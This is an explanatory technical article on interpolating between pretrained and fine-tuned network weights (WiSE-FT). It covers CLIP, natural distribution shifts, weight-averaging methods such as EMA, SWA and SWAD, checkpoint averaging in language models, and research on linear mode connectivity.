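# Interpolating Between Pretrained and Fine-Tuned Weights for Robustness

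## Pretrained models, fine-tuning and distribution shift

Weight interpolation combines two neural networks of the same design into one by averaging their weights, the numbers that determine their behaviour. It is best known for its use in fine-tuning, where a developer trains a large general-purpose network further for a particular task, then averages the weights from before and after that training. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) showed that the averaged network can be more accurate than either original on images unlike those in the task's training data. The averaging takes a few lines of code and no further training, and researchers have since applied it to language models and robots.

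### Weights, logits and loss

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. The input, such as an image given as a list of pixel values, passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the values it receives by some of the weights, adds up the products, typically applies a simple non-linear operation (such as replacing every negative value with zero) and passes the result on. The symbol θ stands for the full list of weights, and f(x, θ) for the network's output on an input x. The network's design, meaning its layers and the connections between them, stays fixed while the weights vary. Two networks of the same design therefore have weight lists of equal length, and weights at the same position in the two lists occupy the same place in the network.

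A network that classifies images outputs one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. For example, if an image's logits are 2 for lemon, 1 for orange and 0 for tennis ball, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The loss is a number that measures how wrong the output is. Classifiers mostly use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. For the image above, the loss is 0.41 if it shows a lemon and 2.41 if it shows a tennis ball. The loss on a dataset is the average over its examples. Training consists of computing the loss on a small batch of examples, working out which way to change each weight to lower the loss, moving all the weights a small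 step that way, and repeating this many thousands of times.

If a network had only two weights, every setting of them would be a point on a map, and the loss at that setting would be the height of the ground there. This surface is called the loss landscape, and training moves the weights downhill on it. The landscape of a network with hundreds of millions of weights can't be drawn, but each model is still a point, two models are still some distance apart, and one can measure the loss along the straight line between them. The landscape also depends on the dataset, so the same weights can have a low loss on daylight photographs and a high loss on pencil drawings.

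### Pretraining, fine-tuning and CLIP

Developers who need a network for a specific task usually start from one already trained on a large, varied dataset, rather than from random weights, and continue training it on their own, smaller dataset. The first stage is called pretraining and the second fine-tuning. Both use much the same procedure but differ in their data and starting weights. Fine-tuning changes the pretrained weights θ0 to θ1. It can be end-to-end, where every weight can change, or it can adjust only the last layer, which produces the logits.

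The early work on interpolating between θ0 and θ1 used CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a model that OpenAI released in January 2021. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying text, so nobody had to sort the images into classes. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. At every training step, the encoders process a batch of N matching pairs (N = 32,768), and the training program measures the similarity of every image vector to every text vector by the cosine of the angle between them. It then adjusts the weights to raise the similarity of the N true pairs and lower that of the N² − N false ones.

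A model trained this way can classify images for a task it was not trained on. One writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a lemon" and "a photo of an orange", then runs the captions through the text encoder and the image through the image encoder. The logit for each class is the similarity between the image and that class's caption, multiplied by a scaling factor that CLIP learned in training. The model predicts the class with the highest logit. This is called zero-shot classification because it uses no labelled examples from the task.

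The wording of the captions matters, partly because a class name alone can be ambiguous. ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs for testing classifiers, has one class for the bird called a crane and another for the construction machine. A single word is also unlike most captions in the training data, which were usually full sentences. For ImageNet, Radford and colleagues wrote 80 caption templates and averaged the resulting text vectors for each class.

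Radford and colleagues use "zero-shot" for unseen datasets, even if the objects in them are familiar to the model, where earlier vision research had mostly used it for unseen categories of object. To collect the training data, they searched for images with a list of 500,000 queries, which included every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. CLIP's training data therefore almost certainly included captioned pictures of lemons. But CLIP has not been trained on the task, with its particular set of classes and way of choosing pictures.

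CLIP is convenient for interpolation because its caption vectors can serve as an ordinary last layer. These vectors do not depend on the image, so we can compute them once and store them as the columns of a matrix W, with one column per class. If g(x) is the vector for image x, the logits are the products of g(x) with the columns of W, apart from the scaling. Wortsman and colleagues start fine-tuning from W and the pretrained image encoder, so θ0 and θ1 have the same number of weights in the same places.

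### Reference and shifted distributions

Researchers usually test a classifier by dividing a dataset at random, training it on one portion and measuring its accuracy on the rest. This guards against a network that has merely memorised its training examples, but it measures performance only on pictures from the same sources and period, taken and selected by people with the same habits. Statisticians call the process that generates such data a distribution.

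The reference distribution is the kind of data the developer fine-tunes on, and accuracy on it is measured with held-out examples. A shifted distribution poses the same task with systematically different data. Many papers call these "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution", but Wortsman and colleagues avoid those terms because a zero-shot model has not trained on either distribution. Loosely speaking, a model is robust if its accuracy holds up under the shift.

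Distribution shifts can be synthetic, where researchers add noise, blur or artificial fog to existing images, or natural, where unmodified images differ because they were collected in another way. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, argue that natural shifts deserve separate study because a classifier in use will meet variations that nobody specified in advance. They used ImageNet because a decade of research had produced many trained models to compare. Its usual version has 1,000 classes and 1.28 million training images, and five other test sets have become the standard ones for measuring robustness to natural shifts from it.

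The mildest shift is ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 new photographs that Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. ImageNet-R, from *The Many Faces of Robustness* by Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), contains 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries, tattoos and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet's annotators had been told to exclude such renditions. ImageNet Sketch contains 50,000 black-and-white sketches, 50 per class, which Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) gathered for *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, largely by searching Google Images for "sketch of" followed by the class name. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues paid people to photograph objects in their homes against randomly assigned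 backgrounds, at random rotations and from random viewpoints. Of its 313 classes, 113 overlap with ImageNet's. ImageNet-A consists of 7,500 unmodified photographs from 200 classes, which Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) selected for *Natural Adversarial Examples* because ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, got them wrong.

These sets measure different things. ImageNet-R and ImageNet Sketch change the style of the picture, ObjectNet changes the setting and the pose, and ImageNet-A is hard partly because its makers chose images that one particular network got wrong. Taori and colleagues compare accuracy on ObjectNet or ImageNet-A with accuracy on ImageNet images from the same classes only, because choosing among 200 options is easier than choosing among 1,000. They also use only natural shifts whose labels people have thoroughly reviewed, so that an ideal classifier should show no large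 drop in accuracy. ObjectNet is a partial exception. They cite a critic who found problems with its labels, though a substantial drop remained after allowing for them.

### Two ways to fail outside the fine-tuning data

If an incidental feature of the images correlates with the correct answer, a network can lower its training loss by relying on that feature. Held-out examples from the same source won't reveal this, because the feature correlates with the answer there too. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that works on the training data and the ordinary test set but fails on data from elsewhere.

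Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American institutions, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans and 1.2% of the others. Ranking scans by institution alone, without looking at the lungs, would therefore place a random scan with pneumonia above a random scan without it about 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The institution could be identified from the images, since a second network they trained to recognise it was right for more than 99.9% of the scans from these two. Geirhos and colleagues, discussing the same case, mention a metal token on the image as one possible clue. Knowing how the first two institutions differ does not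 help to detect pneumonia at a third hospital system, in Indiana.

The pneumonia network could have used this rule. To investigate whether it did, Zech and colleagues built artificial training sets with 10,000 patients from each institution and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between them. When prevalence differed roughly tenfold, the network did better on new scans from the same two institutions than it did with equal prevalence, but this advantage did not carry over to scans from Indiana. We would expect this pattern if the network was using the hospital to predict pneumonia. They caution that they could not fully determine what other differences between the hospitals contributed.

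Any network can learn a shortcut, whether or not it was pretrained. Fine-tuning can also damage abilities the pretrained model already had, because the fine-tuning loss depends only on the fine-tuning data. Suppose CLIP recognises a lemon in a woodcut, and a developer then fine-tunes it on ImageNet, which consists of photographs. Nothing in the loss penalises changes to the weights that CLIP needs for woodcuts, so if changing them helps even a little with photographs, training will change them. Wortsman and colleagues note that Radford and colleagues had already observed in experiments that fine-tuned models can perform worse than the zero-shot model on shifted data.

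The practical difference between these failures is that the developer still has the saved weights θ0 to go back to if fine-tuning damaged an ability, but has no such weights if the network never learned a sound rule.

### The interpolation formula

Going back to θ0 entirely would throw away what fine-tuning achieved. Weight interpolation goes part of the way:

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ0 + αθ1

The mixing coefficient α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the fine-tuned weights in the result. The formula applies to each weight separately. For example, a network might have three weights, equal to (0.20, −1.00, 0.50) before fine-tuning and (0.60, −0.80, 0.50) after it. At α = 0 the formula gives the pretrained weights, and at α = 1 it gives the fine-tuned weights. At α = 0.5 it averages the two values of each weight, which gives (0.40, −0.90, 0.50). The third weight is the same at every α because fine-tuning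 did not change it.

One can also write the formula as θ0 + α(θ1 − θ0), which gives the point a fraction α of the way along the straight line from the pretrained weights to the fine-tuned ones. Varying α moves the model along this line in the loss landscape. Every point on the line is a complete network of the original size and takes no more compute to run than either endpoint.

Interpolating between the weights of two good networks can produce a bad one. For example, a toy network might multiply its input by one weight and then by a second. With weights (1, 1), its output equals its input. The same is true with weights (−1, −1), because the minus signs cancel. Averaging these two sets of weights gives (0, 0), and the resulting network outputs zero for every input.

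## Averaging the weights of a single training run, from 1988

The two settings of the toy network lie far apart, with a region of high loss between them. Weights from nearby steps of one training run are much closer together, and researchers were averaging them decades before anyone averaged a pretrained model with a fine-tuned one. David Ruppert proposed this kind of averaging in a 1988 technical report. In *Acceleration of stochastic approximation by averaging* (1992), Polyak and Juditsky proved how well it works on a range of classical problems.

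### Why noisy steps average out

Each training step estimates the slope of the loss from a small batch of examples, so it contains a random error. Near a minimum, the true slope is close to zero and the errors dominate, so the weights scatter around the minimum instead of settling there. The amount of scatter depends on the learning rate, which multiplies the estimated slope to give the step.

If a single weight θ has loss θ²/2, the minimum is at 0 and the slope at θ is θ. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a random error e of +1 or −1 in each estimate of the slope, a step moves the weight from θ to 0.5θ − 0.5e. If the weight starts at 0.6, the errors +1, −1, +1, −1 move it to −0.2, 0.4, −0.3 and 0.35, where the losses are 0.020, 0.080, 0.045 and 0.061. The average of these four positions is 0.0625, where the loss is only 0.002.

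Averaging works especially well when errors alternate this neatly, but random errors also largely cancel. In the long run, this weight is typically about 0.58 from the minimum, while the average of 100 successive positions is typically about 0.10 away. Cutting the learning rate to 0.1 would reduce the typical distance of a single position to 0.23, but each step would then cover 10% of the remaining distance to the minimum instead of 50%.

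One can also shrink the learning rate during training, for example to 1/t at step t, but convergence can be very slow if the loss is flatter than expected. With a loss of 0.05θ² and no noise, almost a quarter of the initial distance to the minimum remains after a million steps. According to *General Bounds and Finite-Time Improvement for the Kiefer-Wolfowitz Stochastic Approximation Algorithm*, Ruppert and Polyak introduced averaging to address this kind of slow convergence. With averaging, the learning rate can shrink more slowly than 1/t, which keeps the weights moving, and the average removes much of the resulting noise. Polyak and Juditsky proved that the average converges at the fastest possible rate on the problems they studied.

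### Exponential moving averages

An equal average of a whole run includes early weights that are far from the minimum. The exponential moving average (EMA) gives more weight to recent steps:

m_t = βm_(t−1) + (1 − β)θ_t

Here θ_t is the list of weights after step t, so the subscript counts steps and the finished fine-tuned model is θ_T. The decay β is a number just below 1. Each step multiplies everything already in the average by β, so after T steps:

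m_T = β^T m_0 + (1 − β)(θ_T + βθ_(T−1) + … + β^(T−1)θ_1)

After T steps, the starting value m_0 makes up a share β^T of the average, and the weights from the training steps make up the remaining 1 − β^T. With T = 10,000, the starting share is about 37% for β = 0.9999 and less than 0.01% for β = 0.999. If an EMA starts at the pretrained model, the pretrained weights can therefore make up a large share of the average, even if nobody intended to interpolate.

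Starting the average at zero and dividing the result by 1 − β^T removes this share and makes the shares of the training steps add up to 1. Wortsman and colleagues compared this "debiased" average with one started at θ0 while fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet. Interpolating between θ0 and the debiased average, with weight α = 1 − β^T on the debiased average, gives the average started at θ0. In the example above, α is about 0.63.

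In the WiSE-FT experiments, changing β in the average started at θ0 traced the same curve of reference and shifted accuracy as WiSE-FT, which interpolates between the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights. The debiased average improved accuracy on both ImageNet and the shifted sets, and interpolating it with θ0 could improve robustness further. WiSE-FT has the practical advantage that a developer can try many values of α after training, whereas β is normally fixed before training starts.

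### Stochastic weight averaging

Deep-learning practitioners had mostly used EMAs with a learning rate that fell towards zero. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, found that such an average performed about as well as the final weights. Their alternative, stochastic weight averaging (SWA), keeps the learning rate high enough for the weights to go on moving. It has five steps:

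1. Train the network in the usual way, for the full number of epochs (passes through the training data) or about 75% of it.
2. Continue with a constant learning rate, or with a cyclical one that falls linearly from a high value to a low one and then jumps back up.
3. Save the weights after every epoch if the rate is constant, or at the lowest point of each cycle.
4. Average the saved weights equally. A running average is enough, so there is no need to store every copy.
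5. Recompute the batch-normalisation statistics.

The last step matters for networks with batch-normalisation layers, which rescale intermediate values using their mean and standard deviation. During training, these layers keep running estimates of both for later use. The averaged network produces different intermediate values from the original networks, so its statistics have to be measured again. This takes one pass of the training data through the averaged network, without changing its weights.

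Izmailov and colleagues tested SWA on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. SWA raised the accuracy of a 164-layer residual network from 78.5% to 79.8% with the same number of epochs as ordinary training, and to 80.4% with 50% more epochs. On ImageNet, ten epochs of SWA raised the accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 from 76.2% to 77.0%, but some of that gain may come from the additional training, because the comparison was with the model before those epochs.

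The effect was larger in an experiment that used a constant learning rate of 0.05 for all 300 epochs. The individual networks stayed at about 65% accuracy on CIFAR-100, while averaging their weights from epoch 140 onwards gave a network with 81.7% accuracy. This resembles the one-weight example, where every position is some distance from the minimum but their average is close to it.

The resemblance is incomplete, since Polyak and Juditsky's proof relies on a convex, or bowl-shaped, loss, which neural networks do not have. SWA often had a slightly higher training loss than ordinary training, despite its better test accuracy. Izmailov and colleagues attribute the better accuracy to SWA's solution being nearer the centre of a wide, flat region, though they cite an objection that flatness alone cannot explain good performance on new data.

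### SWAD and shifted data

These tests used held-out images from the reference distribution. In *SWAD*, Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021) applied the method to shifted data. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on five collections of images, each divided into several domains. PACS, for example, contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. They left out each domain in turn, trained on the others and measured accuracy on the missing one, using three different splits of the training data. They reserved 20% of the images from the training domains for validation, so the choice of model did not depend on the missing domain.

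Some of these collections are small enough for a network to start overfitting within a few epochs, and SWA would then include the overfitted weights in its average. SWAD (Stochastic Weight Averaging Densely) averages the weights after every step instead of every epoch, and uses the validation loss to decide when to start and stop. Averaging starts when the loss stops improving and ends when the loss stays more than 20% or 30%, depending on the collection, above its level at the start of averaging.

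| Collection | Images | Classes | Domains | Ordinary fine-tuning (%) | SWAD (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PACS | 9,991 | 7 | 4 | 84.2 | 88.1 |
| VLCS | 10,729 | 5 | 4 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| OfficeHome | 15,588 | 65 | 4 | 67.6 | 70.6 |
| TerraIncognita | 24,788 | 10 | 4 | 47.8 | 50.0 |
| DomainNet | 586,575 | 345 | 6 | 44.0 | 46.5 |
| Average | | | | 64.2 | 66.9 |

The table gives accuracy on the missing domains, with Cha and colleagues' own runs of ordinary fine-tuning as the baseline. Their headline gain of 3.6 percentage points is over a published baseline of 63.3%. The 2.7-point gain over their own runs is the fairer comparison, because they trained on DomainNet three times as long as was done for the published baseline.

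In a separate comparison on PACS, an EMA scored 85.5% on the missing domains, against 85.3% without averaging, a difference that was not statistically significant. SWA scored 85.9% and SWAD 87.1%. CutMix, which trains on images pasted together from pieces of others, did almost as well as SWAD on the training domains but fell to 83.8% on the missing ones, so better accuracy on the reference distribution does not guarantee better accuracy under a shift.

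Cha and colleagues also trained on ImageNet and tested on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and other renditions. Accuracy rose from 36.7% to 37.5% with SWA and to 38.8% with SWAD. Unlike an EMA started at θ0, SWAD does not include the pretrained weights in its average, because it starts averaging only once fine-tuning is well under way. Its gains show that averaging late steps can improve accuracy on shifted data without moving the weights back towards θ0.

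### Averaged checkpoints in language models

Language-model developers now often average several checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) from the end of pretraining. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models*, tested this at ByteDance on models with up to 200 billion weights. For a model with 100 billion weights, averaging checkpoints saved while the learning rate was constant raised the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 54.3 to 61.6.

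Developers could otherwise get much of this gain by lowering the learning rate at the end of training. To compare averaging with lowering the rate, Li and colleagues split a run of a 13-billion-weight model after 1.4 trillion tokens (the words and word fragments on which a language model trains). They trained both branches on another 250 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate in one and keeping it constant in the other. The averaged checkpoints from the constant-rate branch were better than the lowered-rate model at first and comparable later. Once the learning rate is very low, the checkpoints are close together and averaging them gains less.

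The spacing between checkpoints also matters. About 8 billion tokens worked well for the 13-billion-weight model, and about 80 billion for the 100-billion-weight model. Early in training, widely spaced checkpoints made the average worse than the latest weights because the older checkpoints were still poor.

Li and colleagues explain the benefit of averaging with a quadratic approximation to the loss, in which errors pointing in different directions partly cancel. If the quadratic is bowl-shaped, the averaged weights have a lower loss than the mean loss of the individual checkpoints, unless the differences between the checkpoints do not affect the loss. But the averaged weights may still be worse than the latest checkpoint, which is the one a developer wants to beat, if that checkpoint is already much better than the older ones.

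*Terminal Shrinkage Averaging Reveals a Schedule-Estimator Interaction in LLM Pretraining* (Ousherovitch and Wang, 2026) addresses this by interpolating between the latest weights and an average of recent checkpoints. More averaging removes noise but also pulls the model back towards older weights. In five runs of a small language model, placing 40% on the average gave the best result, while the average alone did worse than the latest weights. The differences were small, less than 0.001 bits per byte, a measure of how well the model predicts text.

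They also found that averaging changes the best learning rate. Keeping the final rate at 15% of its peak instead of 5% made the latest weights worse but the interpolated model better. For example, averaging the weights before and after one final step halves the distance moved, so the best step is twice as long as it would be without averaging.

Au and Block (2026), in *Training for the Model You Return*, change the training itself. Their method, PACE, maintains an EMA of the weights, regularly pulls the current weights towards it, and returns the EMA as the finished model. On three language models with 1 to 2 billion weights, fine-tuning with PACE gave a lower validation loss than a standard optimiser, with or without an EMA. The validation data was of the same kind as the training data, so this result does not establish a gain under distribution shift.

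Several models released in 2026 are averages of checkpoints. The base model in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) averages its last six checkpoints, about 1.6 billion tokens apart, giving more recent ones larger shares. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes an equal average of six checkpoints from a final stage with a constant learning rate. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports only small improvements, on the German side, from averaging checkpoints at the end of a run whose learning rate had already fallen.

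## Straight paths between trained networks, from 2018

The averages in the previous section combine weights from a single training run. Models from separate runs can lie much further apart, and interpolating between them may produce useless networks even when both models are good. From 2018 onwards, researchers measured how the loss changes along paths between trained networks. Along a straight path, the loss usually becomes high if the two networks were trained independently, but often stays low if both started from the same network after it had been trained for long enough.

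### Why averaging two networks should fail

The toy network in the first section, y = abx, outputs x when its weights (a, b) are (1, 1) or (−1, −1), but it outputs 0 at their midpoint, (0, 0). Averaging works better when the two sets of weights are closer together. For example, the weights (1, 1) and (1.2, 0.9) give outputs of x and 1.08x, which average to 1.04x. The midpoint of those weights, (1.1, 0.95), gives 1.045x.

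In general, the midpoint's output minus the average output is −ΔaΔb/4 times x, where Δa and Δb are the differences between the two networks' weights. This error is −x for the distant pair and 0.005x for the close one. Halving both differences cuts the error to a quarter, so averaging the weights quickly becomes safer as the networks get closer. Deep networks contain similar products because each layer multiplies its weights by values the previous layer computed.

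Another obstacle is that a layer's values, called hidden units, are in an arbitrary order. If we swap two units together with the weights leading into and out of them, the network still computes the same function. A network with H hidden layers of n units each therefore has (n!)^H equivalent arrangements, as Song and Zheng (2026) point out in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*. A single layer of ten units has 3,628,800. Two independent training runs are unlikely to end with the same arrangement, so averaging the resulting networks mixes the weights of unrelated units.

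### The loss barrier

If L(θ) is the loss at weights θ, the loss barrier between two models θA and θB is

B(θA, θB) = max over 0 ≤ α ≤ 1 of [L((1 − α)θA + αθB) − (1 − α)L(θA) − αL(θB)]

The first term is the loss of the interpolated model. The other two terms subtract the endpoint losses, mixed in the same proportions as the weights, so the barrier is the largest rise above the straight line between the endpoint losses. In the toy network, if the correct output is x and we measure squared error at x = 1, the loss is 0 at both endpoints, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and peaks at 1 at the midpoint, so the barrier is 1.

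*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition, while Song and Zheng subtract the higher of the two endpoint losses. The choice matters when the endpoint losses differ, as those of a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version usually do on the fine-tuning data. Suppose these losses are 1.0 and 0.2, and the midpoint's loss is 0.7. That is 0.1 above the average of the endpoint losses but below the higher one, so only the first definition counts it as a barrier.

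Researchers often call a trained solution a mode. Two models have linear mode connectivity if there is no significant barrier on the straight line between them.

### Curved paths

In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of networks from different random weights. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, test error along the straight line between the weights of two VGG-16 networks reached 90%, the same as random guessing. It reached 80% between two 158-layer residual networks and 66% between two wider ones.

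They then looked for a path made of two straight segments. The bend is a full set of weights, which they trained while keeping the two ends fixed. At each training step, they picked a random point on the path, measured the loss there and moved the bend to lower it. After training, the training loss and test error were nearly constant along the whole path.

In *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) independently found similar paths. They placed a chain of points on the straight line between two trained networks, moved each point downhill at right angles to the path, and added points wherever the loss between neighbours was too high. The loss along the finished paths was essentially flat, though the test error rose slightly. They conjecture that good solutions form one connected region.

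The toy network has no such path. To get from (1, 1) to (−1, −1), the weight a must pass through zero, where the output is zero whatever the value of b. Larger networks have more weights, and so more possible paths. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proved a version of both cases for networks with one hidden layer. Each optimiser, the rule that turns slopes into weight changes, places its own limits on the size of the weights. If the network is wide enough, the zero-loss solutions within one optimiser's limits form a connected set. In an example with a narrow network, two popular optimisers, AdamW and Muon, reach zero-loss solutions that no zero-loss path connects.

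They also pretrained copies of GPT-2, an early language model, with each optimiser. The straight path between two copies had a substantial loss barrier even when both were trained with the same optimiser, but they found curved paths with low loss, both between copies trained with the same optimiser and between copies trained with different ones.

Most earlier experiments used image classifiers. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, extended them to a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, and to NanoCLIP, a small CLIP-style model that matches images with text. They moved one trained model towards another a few layers at a time, retraining after each move to bring the loss back down. Moving all the layers at once failed, but this method produced low-loss paths for both kinds of model, with some layers stopping slightly short of the second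 model's weights.

Curved paths are of limited use for weight interpolation because they must first be found. Draxler and colleagues estimate that their method takes about as much computation as training the network once.

### Copies that share the start of their training

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) investigated how much training two networks must share before a straight path connects them. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies and trained both to completion, each with its own random order of examples and random alterations to the images. They then measured the error at 30 evenly spaced points on the line between the copies. They counted the copies as connected if the highest error was less than two percentage points above the mean error of the two copies. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural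 Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) credits them with coining the term "linear mode connectivity".

When they made the copies before any training, so that the copies shared only their random starting weights, the error on the line rose to the level of guessing for every network except a small one that classified handwritten digits. Measured by test error, the copies became connected if they shared the first 3% of training for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, 1.5% for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, 20% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet and 16% for Inception-v3 on ImageNet. Measured by training error, ResNet-50 needed more shared training, and Inception-v3 did not become connected at any copying point they tried.

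Copies made later in training also have less time to drift apart, which could have explained the result. To check, Frankle and colleagues trained the copies of both CIFAR-10 networks for a full-length run after the fork. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiment.

Kwok and colleagues removed the random differences in training, so both copies saw the same examples in the same order and differed only by a small change to one copy's weights at the fork. For ResNet-20, changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to cause a barrier, while changes of the same size made 0.5% of the way through training had much less effect. Rearranging the hidden units of one copy to match the other did not lower the barriers. This suggests that the copies had learned different functions, though a better matching method might find an arrangement that does lower them.

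### Pairs fine-tuned from one pretrained model

Two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model share all of its training. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang compared such pairs with pairs trained from random weights in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020). They used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and four target datasets of 50,000 training images each: chest X-rays, and the photographs, clip art and quick drawings from DomainNet.

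Neyshabur and colleagues generally found no barrier between two models fine-tuned on the same dataset, and some of the interpolated models were slightly better than both endpoints. Pairs trained from random weights had clear barriers, which were a little smaller but still significant when both runs started from the same random weights. They also interpolated between models fine-tuned on different DomainNet domains, such as photographs and clip art. They again found no barrier, and accuracy rose in the middle of the line.

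The fine-tuned pairs were closer together. On clip art, the distance between the weights was 178 for a fine-tuned pair and 822 for a pair trained from random weights. A standard bound shows why this helps. If the slope of the loss changes by at most K per unit of distance, the midpoint's loss exceeds the mean of the endpoint losses by at most K/8 times the squared distance between the endpoints. Halving the distance therefore cuts the maximum excess loss to a quarter, as in the toy network.

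Distance can't fully explain the barriers, however. For the two pairs of networks trained on chest X-rays, the distances were 200 and 255, yet only the pair trained from random weights had a clear barrier. Kwok and colleagues found that larger distances went with larger barriers in their vision experiments, but saw little or no such relationship in fine-tuned language models.

More pretraining does not always help either. They fine-tuned MultiBERT, a language model, from checkpoints saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of the language-understanding tasks they tried, the last checkpoint led to the largest barriers. They saw a similar pattern when they fine-tuned OLMo, a larger language model, on maths problems.

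### The first-order expansion

Calculus gives one explanation for why a straight path can work. Near the pretrained weights, the network's output changes almost in proportion to the change in the weights:

f(x, θ0 + ατ) ≈ f(x, θ0) + α∇f(x, θ0)·τ

Here τ = θ1 − θ0 is the change fine-tuning made to the weights, and ∇f lists how fast the output changes with each weight. The dot product multiplies each rate by the change in its weight and adds up the results.

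If the approximation holds all the way to α = 1, then ∇f·τ is simply the difference between the two models' outputs. Substituting this gives

f(x, θ0 + ατ) ≈ (1 − α)f(x, θ0) + αf(x, θ1)

Interpolating the weights would then give the same logits as running both models and averaging their logits in the same proportions. There would also be no loss barrier between the models. Cross-entropy is convex in the logits, so the loss of the averaged logits can't exceed the average of the two losses.

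In the toy network, moving from (1, 1) towards (1.2, 0.9) gives a true output of (1 + 0.1α − 0.02α²)x. The first-order expansion omits the last term, which grows with the square of the distance, so at α = 1 it gives 1.1x instead of 1.08x. Moving towards (−1, −1), the expansion gives (1 − 4α)x, which is −3x at α = 1, while the true output there is x.

*Flat oceans* (Lanzillotta and Hofmann, 2026) divides what the expansion leaves out into two parts. One comes from changing several layers at once, like the 0.02α² above, and the other from the non-linear operations between layers. Suppose a unit replaces negative values with zero, and it receives −1 in one network and 3 in the other. Its outputs are 0 and 3, which average 1.5. If a midpoint network passes the average input, 1, to this unit, its output is 1. With inputs of 2 and 3, the average output and the midpoint output would both be 2.5.

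In small networks trained on handwritten digits, interactions between layers made up most of the non-linear part throughout training. But Lanzillotta and Hofmann measured this for changes of about 1% of the size of each layer's weights, not for the changes that fine-tuning makes. The expansion may be less accurate for fine-tuning, and a later study of task vectors tested it directly.

### Linear features

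Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity*, compared networks' features, the intermediate values at each layer. They interpolated between two networks' weights and recorded the resulting network's features. They also averaged the two original networks' features in the same proportions. If the two results point in the same direction at every layer, they say the networks have layerwise linear feature connectivity.

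They found this in nearly all layers whenever two networks had linear mode connectivity. Some of these pairs had shared the start of their training. In others, the networks had trained independently, and the researchers had rearranged the hidden units of one to match the other. Independently trained pairs without this rearrangement did not have the property.

If it holds at the output layer and neither network's error exceeds ε, the interpolated network's error is at most 2ε. When both networks give the correct class the highest logit, any average of their logits does too, so the interpolated network can only be wrong where at least one of the originals is. If each has 5% error, the interpolated network has at most 10%, so it can't be no better than guessing, but it can still be noticeably worse than both originals.

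Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, studied models fine-tuned from one pretrained model on different tasks and found that the features of the interpolated model approximately equalled the average of the two fine-tuned models' features, in both length and direction. They call this cross-task linearity, and found it in image and language models, even where the losses did not meet the usual definition of linear mode connectivity. For groups of three models fine-tuned on ImageNet, the accuracy of the averaged weights rose and fell with the accuracy of the averaged logits.

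Cross-task linearity is an observed pattern that isn't guaranteed to hold for every pair of networks. Zhou and colleagues made a first attempt to prove it, and linked it to a flat loss landscape and a short distance between the fine-tuned models.

### From a pretrained model to its descendant

WiSE-FT interpolates between a pretrained model and its own fine-tuned version, whereas most of these experiments interpolate between two fine-tuned models. A flat path in one case does not guarantee a flat path in the other. For example, two fine-tuning runs could start from the same pretrained weights, go around a hill in the loss landscape and end in the same valley. The straight line between the two fine-tuned models would then be flat, but the line from either of them to the pretrained model would cross the hill.

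Neyshabur and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning stays in one basin. They define a basin as a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, with nearly constant loss inside and higher loss outside. However, their whole-network interpolations joined pairs of trained models and did not test the line from the pretrained model. They also gave each network a new, random last layer before fine-tuning, so the starting network could not yet do the task. CLIP's caption vectors avoid this problem by providing a working last layer from the start.

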